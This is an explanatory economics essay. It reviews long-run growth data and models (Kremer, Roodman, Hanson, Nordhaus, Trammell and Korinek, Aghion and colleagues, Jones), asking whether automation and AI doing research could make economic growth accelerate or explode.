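The economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) assembled estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated income per person back to AD 1, in 1990 dollars adjusted for purchasing power, and put bare subsistence at $400 a year. World output is population times income per person. The table combines Kremer's population figures with the income and output figures in David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), which come largely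 from Maddison.

| Period | Population growth per year | Output growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC | under 0.001% | the same, by assumption | about 95,000 years |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.04% | 0.04% | 1,800 years |
| AD 1 to 1500 | 0.06% | 0.07% | 940 years |
| 1500 to the early 1800s | 0.25% | 0.35% | 200 years |
| Early 1800s to recent times | 0.9% | 2.3% | 30 years |

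In the last two rows, the population figures break at 1800 and end in 1990, while the output figures break at 1820 and end in 2019.

Before 1500, nearly all economic growth took the form of more people. World output in 1500 was about 150 times its level in 10,000 BC, but income per person was only about 40% higher. Charles Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999) describes how living standards barely rose for thousands of years while technology improved and populations grew, then shot up in less than two centuries.

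The older figures are very uncertain. Roodman takes his error ranges from HYDE, a database that climate modellers use. They run from 1% either way for the year 2000 to 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. Errors this large cannot remove the modern acceleration, but they could remove the acceleration within the farming era. Even if the population in AD 1 was 75% above or below the usual estimate of 170 million, growth over the preceding ten thousand years averaged between 0.024% and 0.043% a year, a tiny fraction of the modern rate. With the higher population, however, growth over the next fifteen centuries would have been slower than over the previous ten millennia.

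### Why more people could mean faster growth

Kremer's explanation is a loop between population and technology. He starts with a fixed amount of land, so each extra worker adds less output than the last and income per person falls as population rises. Population grows when income is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below, so it settles at the number of people the land can support at that income. In this theory, which comes from Thomas Malthus, a better plough eventually increases the number of farmers but not their income. If land's share of output is a third, as Kremer roughly assumes, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.

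In the other half of the loop, a larger population speeds up technological progress. An idea takes the same resources to invent whether ten people use it or ten million, and one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others. Kremer assumes that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas, and all of them can use every idea. The level of technology, A, therefore grows at the rate g × p, where g is research productivity per person and p is population.

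Population grows in proportion to technology, and technology grows at a rate proportional to population, so the growth rate of population must itself be proportional to population:

growth rate of p = [g / (1 − α)] × p

Here 1 − α is land's share of output. This is the hyperbolic case in which the exponent r equals 2.

Kremer tested the prediction on 37 successive growth rates. Each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher, and a straight line explained 92% of the variation. That figure overstates the fit, because the fast growth of the twentieth century dominates the calculation. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, which suits unevenly spaced data better, the share fell to 62%. The relationship still held, as it did when he used data from after 200 BC only, three alternative population series, or separate figures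 for Europe, China and India.

His most original test compares isolated regions and does not depend on the timing of growth. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, larger regions should have advanced faster. By about 1500, the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmania had better land than Australia but a similar density, and its people lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and bone needles. The inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about four thousand years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that the probability of the five regions falling into this order by chance is 1 in 120.

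The model predicts the ranking of the regions better than the sizes of the gaps between them. To reproduce the Old World's density in 1500, it needs an effect of population on growth about six times as strong as in Kremer's main regression. Even then, it predicts only a sixth of the Americas' actual density. Kremer suggests several explanations, including errors in the early population figures and differences in land quality, and concedes that his simple equations may also be at fault. The regions also differed in climate, crops and animals, so five cases cannot isolate the effect of population. Still, they are evidence against the idea that technology advances at its own pace wherever people live.

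### A smooth curve or a series of jumps

Kremer was explaining the past, and his full model has population growth eventually slowing. Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, asked what the record implies if the acceleration continues. He chose world output over population as the better measure of a society's capacity to innovate, and in his preferred version he used data from 10,000 BC to 2019. His equation, stated informally, is:

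growth rate of Y = sYᴮ + δ + a random shock

Y is world output, s and δ are constants, and B is the strength of the feedback, so B + 1 corresponds to the exponent r. When B is above zero, the growth rate tends to rise with output. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the feedback part of the growth rate rises by about 46% each time output doubles.

The random term represents shocks such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Because each shock affects later growth, the equation yields a range of possible histories. In one of the twenty that Roodman plotted, output became infinite by 3000 BC, while in others it was still finite in AD 5000. Actual world output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of ten thousand simulated histories. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. Instead, output became infinite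 by 2047 in half of the simulations starting from 2019, with a 95% range of sixteen years either side, and the chance of it never doing so was about one in 10⁶⁹.

That last figure is valid only within the fitted equation. When Roodman started from one million BC instead of 10,000 BC, the equation implied a 98% chance that early humans would never take off, whereas take-off is almost certain from the later date. He prefers the later start because language, which lets ideas spread quickly, appeared long after one million BC.

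In his plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman, like Ord, takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the equation leaves something out: inventions take time to spread, people change how much they invest, and the economy runs on a limited flow of energy. When he simulated a version in which production depletes natural resources, output exploded and then collapsed. He therefore reads the prediction as evidence of instability in either direction. If the long-run pattern continues, he expects another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI.

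In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) interprets a similar record as a few long periods of steady growth, separated by jumps to faster rates. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers. In the industrial economy, the doubling time is still slowly approaching 6.3 years. Hanson suggests that a faster mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or density.

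His forecast assumes that the next jump will resemble earlier ones. Each new mode had grown more than a hundred times faster than the one before, so the next would double output every one to three weeks. To estimate the date, he counted how many times output had doubled under each earlier mode. Depending on the method, the next jump was due in 1976, in 1996, or at various dates between 2067 and 2120. It might come with little warning. In his illustration, the new mode raises the growth rate by 6% in 2041, for example from 4% to 4.24%, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

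Hanson tried the same methods on data ending in 1900. A simple sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it put the arrival of industrial growth too late. His method thus estimated how fast a new mode grows better than when it arrives. Forecasting the next jump requires estimating both from only two or three past cases.

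### Reconstructed figures and missed dates

Kremer and Roodman both take most of their early population figures from the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who admitted that their treatment of the earliest periods was hypothetical. They added, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." For prehistory, Kremer used a set of 1960 estimates that Hanson dismissed as speculation. Hanson replaced them with a set that included a 1984 estimate of half a million people for the period from one million to 500,000 BC. Roodman found that the area and density stated for that estimate multiply to 9.65 million.

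Early output is even less certain, because scholars infer much of it from population. DeLong (1998) built the million-year output series that Hanson used. From the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War, faster population growth went with higher income, and DeLong applied this relationship to all earlier periods. His method has income per person rising from $404 to $494 between AD 1 and 1000, while Maddison's later estimates have it falling from $467 to $453. DeLong also multiplied total growth between 1800 and 2000 by four to allow for new and better goods, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year only to modern growth.

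Roodman's own series has a related weakness. He filled gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population, so in his data income drops slightly after the Black Death, when historians think it rose in Europe. His output figures before 1500 are therefore not evidence of acceleration independent of the population figures. Random errors matter less, since scaling ancient output up or down by as much as a factor of 2.7 moved the date when projected output becomes infinite only to 2043 or 2050.

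The choice of curve is harder to settle. Hanson found that his sum of four exponentials differed from the data by 1.8% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. But his sum has eight adjustable numbers, a starting level and a growth rate for each exponential, while a hyperbola has only three. Kremer tested for a sudden break in 1800 and found none in the full sample, but he did find one when he ended the data at 1960.

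Roodman's results contain stronger evidence of a break. He refitted his equation to the data before each date and checked where the next observation fell in the predicted range. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and all four observations since 1990 were low. If the equation were right, high and low values would be scattered at random. The Industrial Revolution and the slower growth that followed therefore both look like more than random variation around a smooth curve.

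Ben Garfinkel's 2020 essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* questioned the whole pattern and began a long online debate. Roodman read it as rejecting Kremer's case, in which growth is strictly proportional to size, and replied that any B above zero still leads to infinity. That is mathematically correct, but a positive B fitted across two jumps does not show that growth was rising between them. Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, judged the data a reasonable though ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, which seems fair.

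*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that TFP rises by roughly the same absolute amount each year, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Between these increases, percentage growth slows. If TFP starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% in the first year but by only 1% a year after half a century. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports strong evidence for this pattern in the United States. If the pattern holds, even a steady exponential trend overstates TFP growth between the increases.

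Recent growth is the most direct evidence against the hyperbola. American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration in living memory. A smooth hyperbola with an exponent of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 would have world output growing at nearly 9% a year by 2026, about three times the actual pace. The projected date of infinity also keeps moving later. Roodman's method gave 2031 using data up to 2000, and nineteen more years of data moved the date to 2047. DeLong's data gave 2022, and a hyperbola that Hanson fitted for comparison reached infinity in 2004.

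### How the loop broke

Kremer's theory gives a reason for the slowdown. His simple model assumed that population adjusts at once to the number of people the land can support. In his full model, population takes time to adjust and can grow only so fast. As ideas arrive faster, births eventually fail to keep up, and income per person starts to climb. Above a certain income, people have fewer children. Kremer cites several possible causes: higher wages mean parents give up more income to spend time raising children, women's time in particular becomes more valuable, and parents invest more in education.

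This change is the demographic transition. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Richer societies still invested in machines and research, but extra output no longer produced extra people, so growth in the number of potential inventors stopped speeding up. Davidson argues in a report for Open Philanthropy that capital and technology did not have increasing returns by themselves, so economic growth stopped accelerating.

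Kremer worked out research exponents that fit both the old acceleration and the modern steadiness. He let new technology depend on population raised to the power 1.2 and on existing technology raised to the power 0.4. The same equation then gives three different results:

- If population expands to match what technology can support, its growth rate rises in proportion to its size, as in the distant past.
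- If population grows by 1% a year regardless of output, technology settles at growth of 2% a year.
- If population stops growing, the growth rate of technology falls by about a third each time technology doubles.

He chose the exponents to produce the first two results, so matching them does not test the theory. The model does show that steady growth at the frontier can follow an earlier feedback loop and may depend on a growing population. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson draws the same conclusion from models in which ideas get harder to find. Those models give no reason to expect faster growth after 1880.

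### What AI would have to change

Davidson argues that AI could restore the loop because output can buy more AI workers and researchers. A company with rising profits cannot create a thousand more human engineers on demand, but if AI could do engineering, the company could buy the computers to run a thousand AI engineers.

A machine population could also grow faster than a human one. A human worker takes about two decades to raise, and world population growth has never exceeded about 2% a year, so even if fertility had never fallen, the original loop could not have produced 30% growth through births. Chip factories and power stations also take time to build, but biology does not limit how fast their numbers can grow.

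The history supports this argument only up to a point. Growth at the frontier has been steady for about two of the past 120 centuries, and no established theory requires it to stay that way, so it is a mistake to treat 2% growth as a law of nature. The chance of another break depends on what determines when breaks occur. If they arrive at random in calendar time, two in twelve thousand years implies a chance of less than 2% per century. If they arrive after a certain number of doublings of output, as Hanson supposes, the next could come within decades. Two breaks are too few to show which assumption is right. Neither assumption determines whether growth would speed up or slow down, and with births falling, the same theory of ideas also allows growth to fade.

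The record also cannot identify AI as the next cause. In every period it covers, the loop depended on people, who needed land and food and had to learn from one another. The curves that Roodman and Hanson fitted contain no term for AI and would give the same dates if nobody had built a computer. Whether machines can take over people's role in the loop depends on how well they substitute for human workers, and estimates of ancient population and output contain no information about that.

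## Growth theory when machines replace labour in production

In growth theory, if machines could do people's work, including building more machines, ordinary saving and investment would be enough to speed up growth. The size and length of the acceleration would depend on how completely machines replaced people and on what else production needs.

### Machines that build machines

In the simplest case, a machine can do anything a worker can, so firms care only about the total amount of work done. Trammell and Korinek write output as

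Y = AK + BL

Here K is the stock of machines, L is a fixed number of workers, and A and B are the yearly output of one machine and one worker. Because the economy can turn output into new machines, A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

Suppose that A is one half, that the economy invests 30% of its output, and that 5% of machines wear out each year. A hundred machines produce the equivalent of 50 new ones. The economy builds 15 and loses 5, so it has 110 machines the next year and 121 the year after. Output growth approaches 10% a year even though technology does not improve. Investment from the workers' output, BL, adds a few more machines, but BL never grows, so its share of total output falls towards zero.

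Today's economy can't keep growing just by adding machines, because production still needs workers, who are in limited supply. Each extra machine therefore adds less output than the last, until all investment goes to replacing machines that wear out. A machine that needs no worker adds as much output as the one before it.

If A also rises, growth accelerates. Suppose machines become 2% more productive each year, so that A doubles in 35 years. Every hundred machines then yield 30 new ones a year, while 5 are lost. Including the 2% improvement in existing machines, output growth rises from about 12% at the start to about 27% after 35 years, and it keeps rising. This is close to the double-exponential path.

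People this rich might save less, but the return on saving rises with A, since a machine is a better investment the more machines it can build. Trammell and Korinek show that saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration unless people respond less and less to high returns as they grow richer.

The same growth is possible even if some industries still need workers. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can build more machines without workers, but making consumer goods requires both. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers in consumer goods is exactly one, and capital receives a third of the income from those goods, then 30% annual growth in machines raises consumption by 10% a year, and workers keep the other two thirds of the income. If the elasticity is below one, the supply of labour limits consumption however many machines there are.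 Trammell and Korinek set this economy aside because fast growth with a steady labour share requires an elasticity of exactly one.

Full automation doesn't require machines to keep getting cheaper. Trammell and Korinek adapt an argument of Hanson's, in which wages rise until a robot at a constant price is worth buying. In their version, firms start to build robots when the value of equipment per worker exceeds the price of a robot multiplied by α/(1 − α), where α is equipment's share of income. If α is a third and a robot that can replace a worker costs $1 million, the switch comes when equipment per worker passes $500,000. Their argument implies that full automation will eventually happen if equipment per worker keeps growing and someone can build a machine able to do all human work at some price, though we can't use growth theory to show that such a machine is possible.

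### Nordhaus's supply-side model

Nordhaus asked what happens when machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people. In his supply-side model, only information technology counts as capital, and he groups all other capital with labour. The economy invests a constant share of its output. In his simulation, labour is constant and technical progress makes capital 10% more effective each year, about the rate at which computers were getting cheaper relative to other consumer goods.

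Output growth in this model is capital's share of income multiplied by the growth of effective capital, the number of machines adjusted for quality. Labour contributes nothing to growth because its quantity is fixed. Growth therefore depends on how capital's share changes as effective capital accumulates. The ratio of capital's income to labour's income is proportional to effective capital per worker raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Nordhaus set σ at 1.25, which makes the power 0.2, so the ratio doubles each time effective capital grows 32-fold. If σ is 0.5, the power is −1, and the ratio halves each time effective capital doubles.

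The table applies this rule to an economy in which capital initially earns a third of income and the number of workers stays the same. Each entry gives output as a multiple of its starting level, with capital's share of income in brackets.

| Effective capital | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.25 | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 (5%) | 2.2 (33%) | 2.4 (44%) | 4 (83%) |
| 1,000 times | 1.5 (0.05%) | 10 (33%) | 31 (67%) | 334 (99.8%) |
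| 1 million times | 1.5 (near 0%) | 100 (33%) | 7,500 (89%) | 333,000 (near 100%) |

With an elasticity of 1.25, the economy at first looks much like one with an elasticity of one. But as capital's share approaches 100%, output becomes almost proportional to effective capital, and the economy behaves like the one in which machines build machines. Output is invested in more capital, which in turn produces nearly all the output, and each unit of capital improves by 10% a year. In the limit, the part of growth that comes from new investment therefore doubles about every seven years.

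Nordhaus found this so surprising that he ran a simulation to check that it was not a mistake or something that could happen only millennia from now. In the simulation, growth crossed 20% a year, his threshold for a Singularity, when capital's share of income passed about 80%. After about 70 years, growth exceeded 200% a year, the top of his chart's scale. Wages also grew rapidly, because total income grew faster than labour's share of it shrank.

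If the elasticity is below one, capital's share instead falls towards zero. Even rapid improvement in machines then adds almost nothing to output, and growth falls to the growth rate of labour, which is zero in this example. In the table, output never exceeds one and a half times its starting level. If the elasticity is exactly one, capital's share of income stays at a third and output grows steadily at 5% a year.

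An elasticity barely above one gives the same final result as 1.25, but far more slowly. Raising capital's share from 33% to 80% requires effective capital to grow about 33,000-fold when the elasticity is 1.25. When it is 1.05, effective capital must grow by a factor of about nine billion billion. Nordhaus chose 1.25 for illustration, and the 70-year figure depends on that choice. His model shows that gradual improvement in machines could be enough to produce a Singularity, but it is not evidence that the elasticity is above one.

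### Where the spending goes

Substitution between consumer goods also matters. In Nordhaus's demand-side model, consumers choose between two goods that he calls information and handicrafts. Productivity rises by 10% a year in information and not at all in handicrafts, so information becomes cheaper relative to handicrafts. Growth in total consumption is the average of the two industries' growth rates, weighted by spending on each.

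When the price of information halves relative to handicrafts, an elasticity of 1.25 means that people buy about 2.4 times as much information relative to handicrafts, so relative spending on information rises by 19%. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy only 41% more, and relative spending on information falls by 29%. As information keeps getting cheaper, nearly all spending goes to information in the first case, and consumption growth approaches 10% a year. In the second case, nearly all spending goes to handicrafts, and growth approaches zero.

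William Baumol had described the second outcome in 1967, and it became known as the cost disease. Because workers can move between industries, wages in the slow industry have to keep up with wages in the fast one. Its productivity doesn't keep up, so its costs rise. If people still want its product, they spend a growing share of their income on it. In 1985, Baumol and two colleagues reported that the output of America's slow and fast industries had grown roughly in step since the Second World War, while the slow industries' share of spending and employment had risen dramatically. Nordhaus objected that the output indexes of the time biased this comparison. He used the term "cost euphoria" for the opposite possibility, in which spending shifts toward the fast-improving goods.

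Coey (2025) points out that Baumol's original stagnation argument assumes that people always consume the two goods in the same proportions. If people are willing to give up some housing for more software, labour could end up entirely in either industry or stay divided between them. The cost disease therefore depends on tastes as well as productivity. Nordhaus's simple version assumes that income doesn't affect how people divide their budgets when prices are the same.

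Nordhaus applied the example to computers, which made up about 2% of American consumption in 2000. With an elasticity of 1.25, their share would have risen to 2.6% in a decade, which is almost exactly what happened. This shift would have added only 0.06 percentage points to annual consumption growth by the end of the decade. At the same pace, computers would take about 155 years from 2000 to reach half of consumption. A match over ten years is also weak evidence about the elasticity in general, and when Nordhaus tested many consumer goods together, he found that spending shifted slightly towards the slow industries.

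The demand-side mechanism is also weaker in principle. People consume the fast-improving good rather than reinvest it to produce more, so total growth cannot exceed growth in the fastest-growing industry. In Nordhaus's example, that limit is 10% a year, half his threshold for a Singularity.

### Tasks and bottlenecks

The models discussed so far treat labour as a single input, although machines usually take over particular pieces of work. Joseph Zeira's early model of this process, from 1998, divides production into tasks that machines take over one by one. In its simplest form, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, so each newly automated task raises both capital's share of income and the growth rate. But both stayed roughly constant in the twentieth century, even though machines took over many tasks.

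Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, combine automation with Baumol's cost disease. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks below one, so that every task is essential. Machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest, with capital and labour each spread evenly over their own tasks. As machines multiply, automated goods become cheap and their share of spending falls, which lowers capital's share of income. Automating more tasks pushes capital's share back up. Capital's share therefore depends on how fast machines accumulate relative to how fast new tasks are automated.

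An example with two equally important tasks and an elasticity of substitution of one half shows how strongly a bottleneck can limit output. Total output is 2/(1/x + 1/y), where x and y are the amounts of the two tasks. When both are 1, output is 1. If machines raise x to 10 while y stays at 1, output rises to 1.82, and if they raise x to 100, it rises to 1.98. As x grows without limit, output approaches 2. If the workers who used to do the first task move to the second and double y, the limit rises to 4.

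In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call such tasks weak links because output depends most on whichever task is scarcest. The gain from making a good abundant also depends on its share of spending. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, an unlimited supply of a good that makes up 2% of spending, as computers did in 2000, raises total consumption by only about 2%. In Nordhaus's demand-side example, where the elasticity is 1.25, that good would eventually make up nearly all of consumption.

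Progress since the Second World War fits the bottleneck view. Aghion and colleagues note that the fastest computers became about a hundred billion times faster, yet economic growth did not accelerate. Power stations improved only modestly in that time, and Carnot's theorem limits how much heat they can turn into work. But computers had taken over only some tasks, so this history can't show what would happen if machines took over all of them.

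**Automating a constant fraction.** Suppose each year machines take over 1% of the tasks that people still do. After about 70 years, people do half as many tasks. Each remaining task then has twice as many workers, and half as many tasks limit output. With an elasticity of one half, these effects together quadruple the output that the workforce can support. That is growth of 2% a year, and it continues as long as machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks each year. This requires modest investment, since the stock of machines also has to grow by only 2% a year.

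Aghion and colleagues simulate such a path, in which growth is steady at about 2% and capital's share rises from zero and levels off at around a third. Workers still receive about two thirds of income while doing a shrinking fraction of the tasks, because their tasks are the scarce ones. Automation here raises the productivity of labour rather than of capital, because it concentrates workers on fewer tasks and spreads machines over more. An economy could therefore automate nearly everything over centuries without growth accelerating.

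Growth on this path has an upper limit. Suppose the economy invests 21% of output, 5% of machines wear out each year, and machines could produce output worth their own cost in a year if they did all the tasks. The stock of machines then can't grow faster than 16% a year for long. If machines took over more than about 8% of the remaining tasks each year, the output that workers could support would grow faster than 16% a year, and machines would become scarcer than people. Some people would then work on tasks that machines could do. An extra machine would do what an extra worker could, and the economy would grow as if automation were already complete. Trammell and Korinek attribute this result to Korinek and Suh (2024).

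**Automating everything.** If machines take over the last human tasks, the bottleneck disappears and output again becomes proportional to the number of machines. With the same numbers, output triples in a single leap, and growth then rises from 2% to 16% a year. The leap is large because the last few tasks had accounted for two thirds of all income. If the machines also improve, the growth rate rises without limit, as it does when machines build machines.

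The change of growth regime requires automating all tasks, but Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation showed that output can still rise a great deal if people keep doing a few of them. If automation stopped permanently at 99% of tasks, their formula with an elasticity of substitution of one half would cap output at 10,000 times what the workforce could produce without machines. Economists who cite bottlenecks therefore need to show that the remaining tasks are numerous or hard to substitute, not just that some will remain. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the great majority of the weak links. For example, computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

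Steady growth in the task model also requires automation to be the only kind of progress. But tractors and computers keep improving after they replace people, and Aghion and colleagues find that growth generally isn't steady when machines improve in this way. In one of their simulations, general technology improves by 2% a year and tasks are automated at the rate that keeps capital's share constant for 150 years, yet output growth rises throughout. Because growth can accelerate while capital's share stays constant, the share is a less reliable sign of acceleration than Nordhaus's model suggests.

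In Jones and Tonetti's model, people and machines improve at different rates in each task. Automating a task brings little gain at first, because firms switch to a machine when its cost for the task falls to the worker's. The gain comes later, as machines continue to improve faster than people. In their simulations, growth accelerates slowly because weak links, the tasks with low productivity, limit total output.

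New kinds of work could keep people necessary. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have suggested that people may invent new tasks as quickly as they automate old ones, which would also explain the steady growth of the past. Trammell and Korinek accept that this has happened but expect it to end if machines acquire every human ability. People have a finite set of physical and mental capacities, and a machine with all of them could do the new tasks too. This argument is about ability, so it doesn't cover services that customers want from a person.

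Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between economists' modest growth forecasts and AI researchers' large ones mostly to the weight economists give to bottlenecks. Existing data may not settle how much weight bottlenecks deserve. *Comment on Barnett 2025* discusses estimates in which AI multiplies the remote workforce by a thousand. Output rises by a factor of 300 if the elasticity of substitution between remote work and other work is 10, but only by a factor of 1.5 to 3 if it is 0.5.

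According to the critique, past shifts in remote work were far smaller, and an elasticity measured on small changes can fall quickly when the change is large. A clinic might move most consultations online at little cost and still be unable to operate on anyone remotely. The elasticity would look high while consultations were moving online, then drop to almost zero once only operations were left. This objection weakens any case for an explosion that relies on a high measured elasticity, but it does not apply to full automation, in which machines would perform the operations too.

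### Land, energy and materials

Machines that replaced every worker would still need land, energy and raw materials. If the supply of these is fixed and nothing can substitute for them well, output eventually stops growing and the owners of natural resources receive almost all income. Trammell and Korinek think such a hard limit is unlikely to take effect in the foreseeable future. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, and that share is not clearly rising. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it.

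They therefore focus on a milder limit, in which the elasticity between natural resources and everything else is exactly one. The resources' share of income then stays constant, and steady growth follows a simple formula:

g = gA/(1 − capital share)

Here gA is the rate of technological progress. The formula adds up the effects of successive rounds of investment. A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%, and with constant saving the capital stock eventually rises by 1% too. If capital's share is 33%, the extra capital raises output by another 0.33%, which leads to still more capital, and so on until output has risen by a total of 1.5%. If capital's share is 95%, the rounds shrink much more slowly and the total is 20%.

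Suppose technology improves by 1% a year. If automation raises capital's share from 33% to 95%, leaving 5% for resources, growth rises from 1.5% a year to 20%. The resource limit keeps growth steady instead of accelerating, but the rate would still meet Nordhaus's threshold or come very close to it. If technology stopped improving, growth would stop too, because the extra machines would have to share the same land.

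The formula gives the eventual growth rate, not the time needed to reach it. With a capital share of 95%, the approach can be very slow. If the economy invested 25% of its output, 5% of capital wore out each year, and capital at first produced a third of its own value in a year, output growth would start at about 4% a year and take about 80 years to reach 10%. If the new machines instead produced twice their value each year, growth would start far above 20% and fall towards it. Growth in the early decades therefore depends on how quickly a machine can earn back its cost, which A measured in the simplest model.

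Resources could also limit growth more than the formula assumes. Trammell and Korinek acknowledge that the resource share of income may have stayed low only because people kept finding ways to use resources more efficiently. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs are often well below one over short periods, though they rise considerably over longer ones.

If the elasticity were one half and resources earned 5% of income today, unlimited amounts of everything else would raise output only 20-fold, unless people learned to use resources more efficiently. An economy growing 20% a year would reach that limit in less than 17 years, and after that output could grow only as fast as resource efficiency improved. Resource owners would already be taking half of all income when output was ten times today's level, so the constraint would be visible well before the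 economy reached the limit.

Nordhaus points to computing as evidence that resource efficiency can improve very quickly. He roughly estimates that the energy needed for each calculation has fallen by a factor of ten trillion since ENIAC, an early computer that needed about 150 kilowatts of power. He argues that industry could, in principle, cut its use of materials and energy per unit of output as fast as output grows. But a calculation has no fixed size, so it can shrink to almost nothing in a way that people and their houses cannot. Aghion and colleagues warn that even a superintelligent machine would have to obey the second law of thermodynamics, so improvement could be slowest in the processes that everything else needs.

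If energy use rose in step with output at Nordhaus's threshold of 20% a year, it would multiply 5,000-fold in about 47 years and come close to all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. At 2% a year, the same increase would take about 430 years. The sunlight limit would therefore still allow decades of growth at 20%, while a 20-fold limit would end the boom within a generation.

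## Growth theory when machines do the research

Machines that can do research could speed up growth both by increasing in number and by improving technology, including the technology they run on. This is Good's argument in economic form. By adding machines to their existing equation for how research produces technology, economists can derive a condition for an explosion, which Good had only asserted would come.

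### Why steady growth needs more and more researchers

In Paul Romer's 1990 model, a landmark of endogenous growth theory, each researcher adds a fixed percentage to existing technology every year, so doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. But technology in the leading economies has advanced at a roughly constant rate for more than a century, even though the number of researchers has grown greatly.

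Charles Jones proposed a correction in 1995. His equation is:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

- A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the amount that research adds to it per year.
- L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each one is.
- λ shows how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time. It is at most one. If it is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.
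- β shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 1, a given number of researchers can sustain only half the growth rate once technology has doubled.

Romer's version is the case in which λ is 1 and β is 0.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δL^λ/A^β. For growth to stay steady, the top and bottom of this fraction must grow at the same rate, so technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research. A common estimate for the whole American economy is about one third, so the number of researchers has to grow by 3% a year for technology to grow by 1% a year.

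If the number of researchers stops growing, progress slows but never ends. Suppose λ is 1, β is 3 and technology is growing by 1% a year. With a constant number of researchers, technology takes 233 years to double, instead of the 70 it would take at a steady 1%, and by then it is growing by only an eighth of a percent a year. The next doubling takes almost 1,900 years.

### Replacing researchers with computing power

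Now suppose that AI can do everything a researcher does. The supply of research labour is then the amount of computing power, C, multiplied by the labour that AI software gets out of each unit of it. If A stands for the efficiency of that software, L equals CA. Ord substitutes this into Jones's equation:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

With a fixed stock of chips, this is the feedback equation from the start of the subject, with the exponent r equal to 1 + λ − β. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. But ideas have become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth therefore accelerates if λ/β is greater than one. The computer scientists Ray Solomonoff, in 1985, and Hans Moravec, in 1999, had made the same substitution in their models of AI speeding up Moore's law.

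The ratio λ/β determines whether an explosion happens, but estimating when it happens also requires the difference λ − β. Suppose software efficiency initially triples every year. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the formula reaches infinity in about nine years. If they are 0.06 and 0.05, the ratio is still 1.2, but the formula takes 91 years to reach infinity.

Ord points out that this model describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the number of AI researchers grows without limit but none of them becomes more intelligent. He considers this something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on raising its own intelligence.

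*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that the same feature makes an explosion look too easy. If numbers can always make up for ability, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates efficiency, the research output per unit of computing on tasks that AI can do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. Greater efficiency is like population growth among the automated researchers, while greater capability is like automation in the task model of production, with computing power in place of capital.

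### Automating research but not production

Research needs machines, and building them uses up output. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which capital can do the research but people still have to produce the goods. Output is proportional to technology (A) times the number of workers (L), and capital grows with output. Research effort therefore grows in line with AL, and the condition for an explosion is again that λ/β is above one.

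If the ratio is one third, automating research raises the long-run growth rate of technology only from one third to one half of the population growth rate. A 1% increase in the number of workers eventually raises capital by 1%, and the extra research raises technology by a third of a percent. Better technology raises output and capital by another third of a percent, which adds a ninth of a percent to technology, and so on. The series 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … adds up to one half. The table shows how the result depends on the ratio when population grows by 1% a year.

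| Returns to research (λ/β) | Technology growth if people do the research | Technology growth if capital does the research |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.33% | 0.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 9% |
| Above 1 | above 1% | accelerates without limit |

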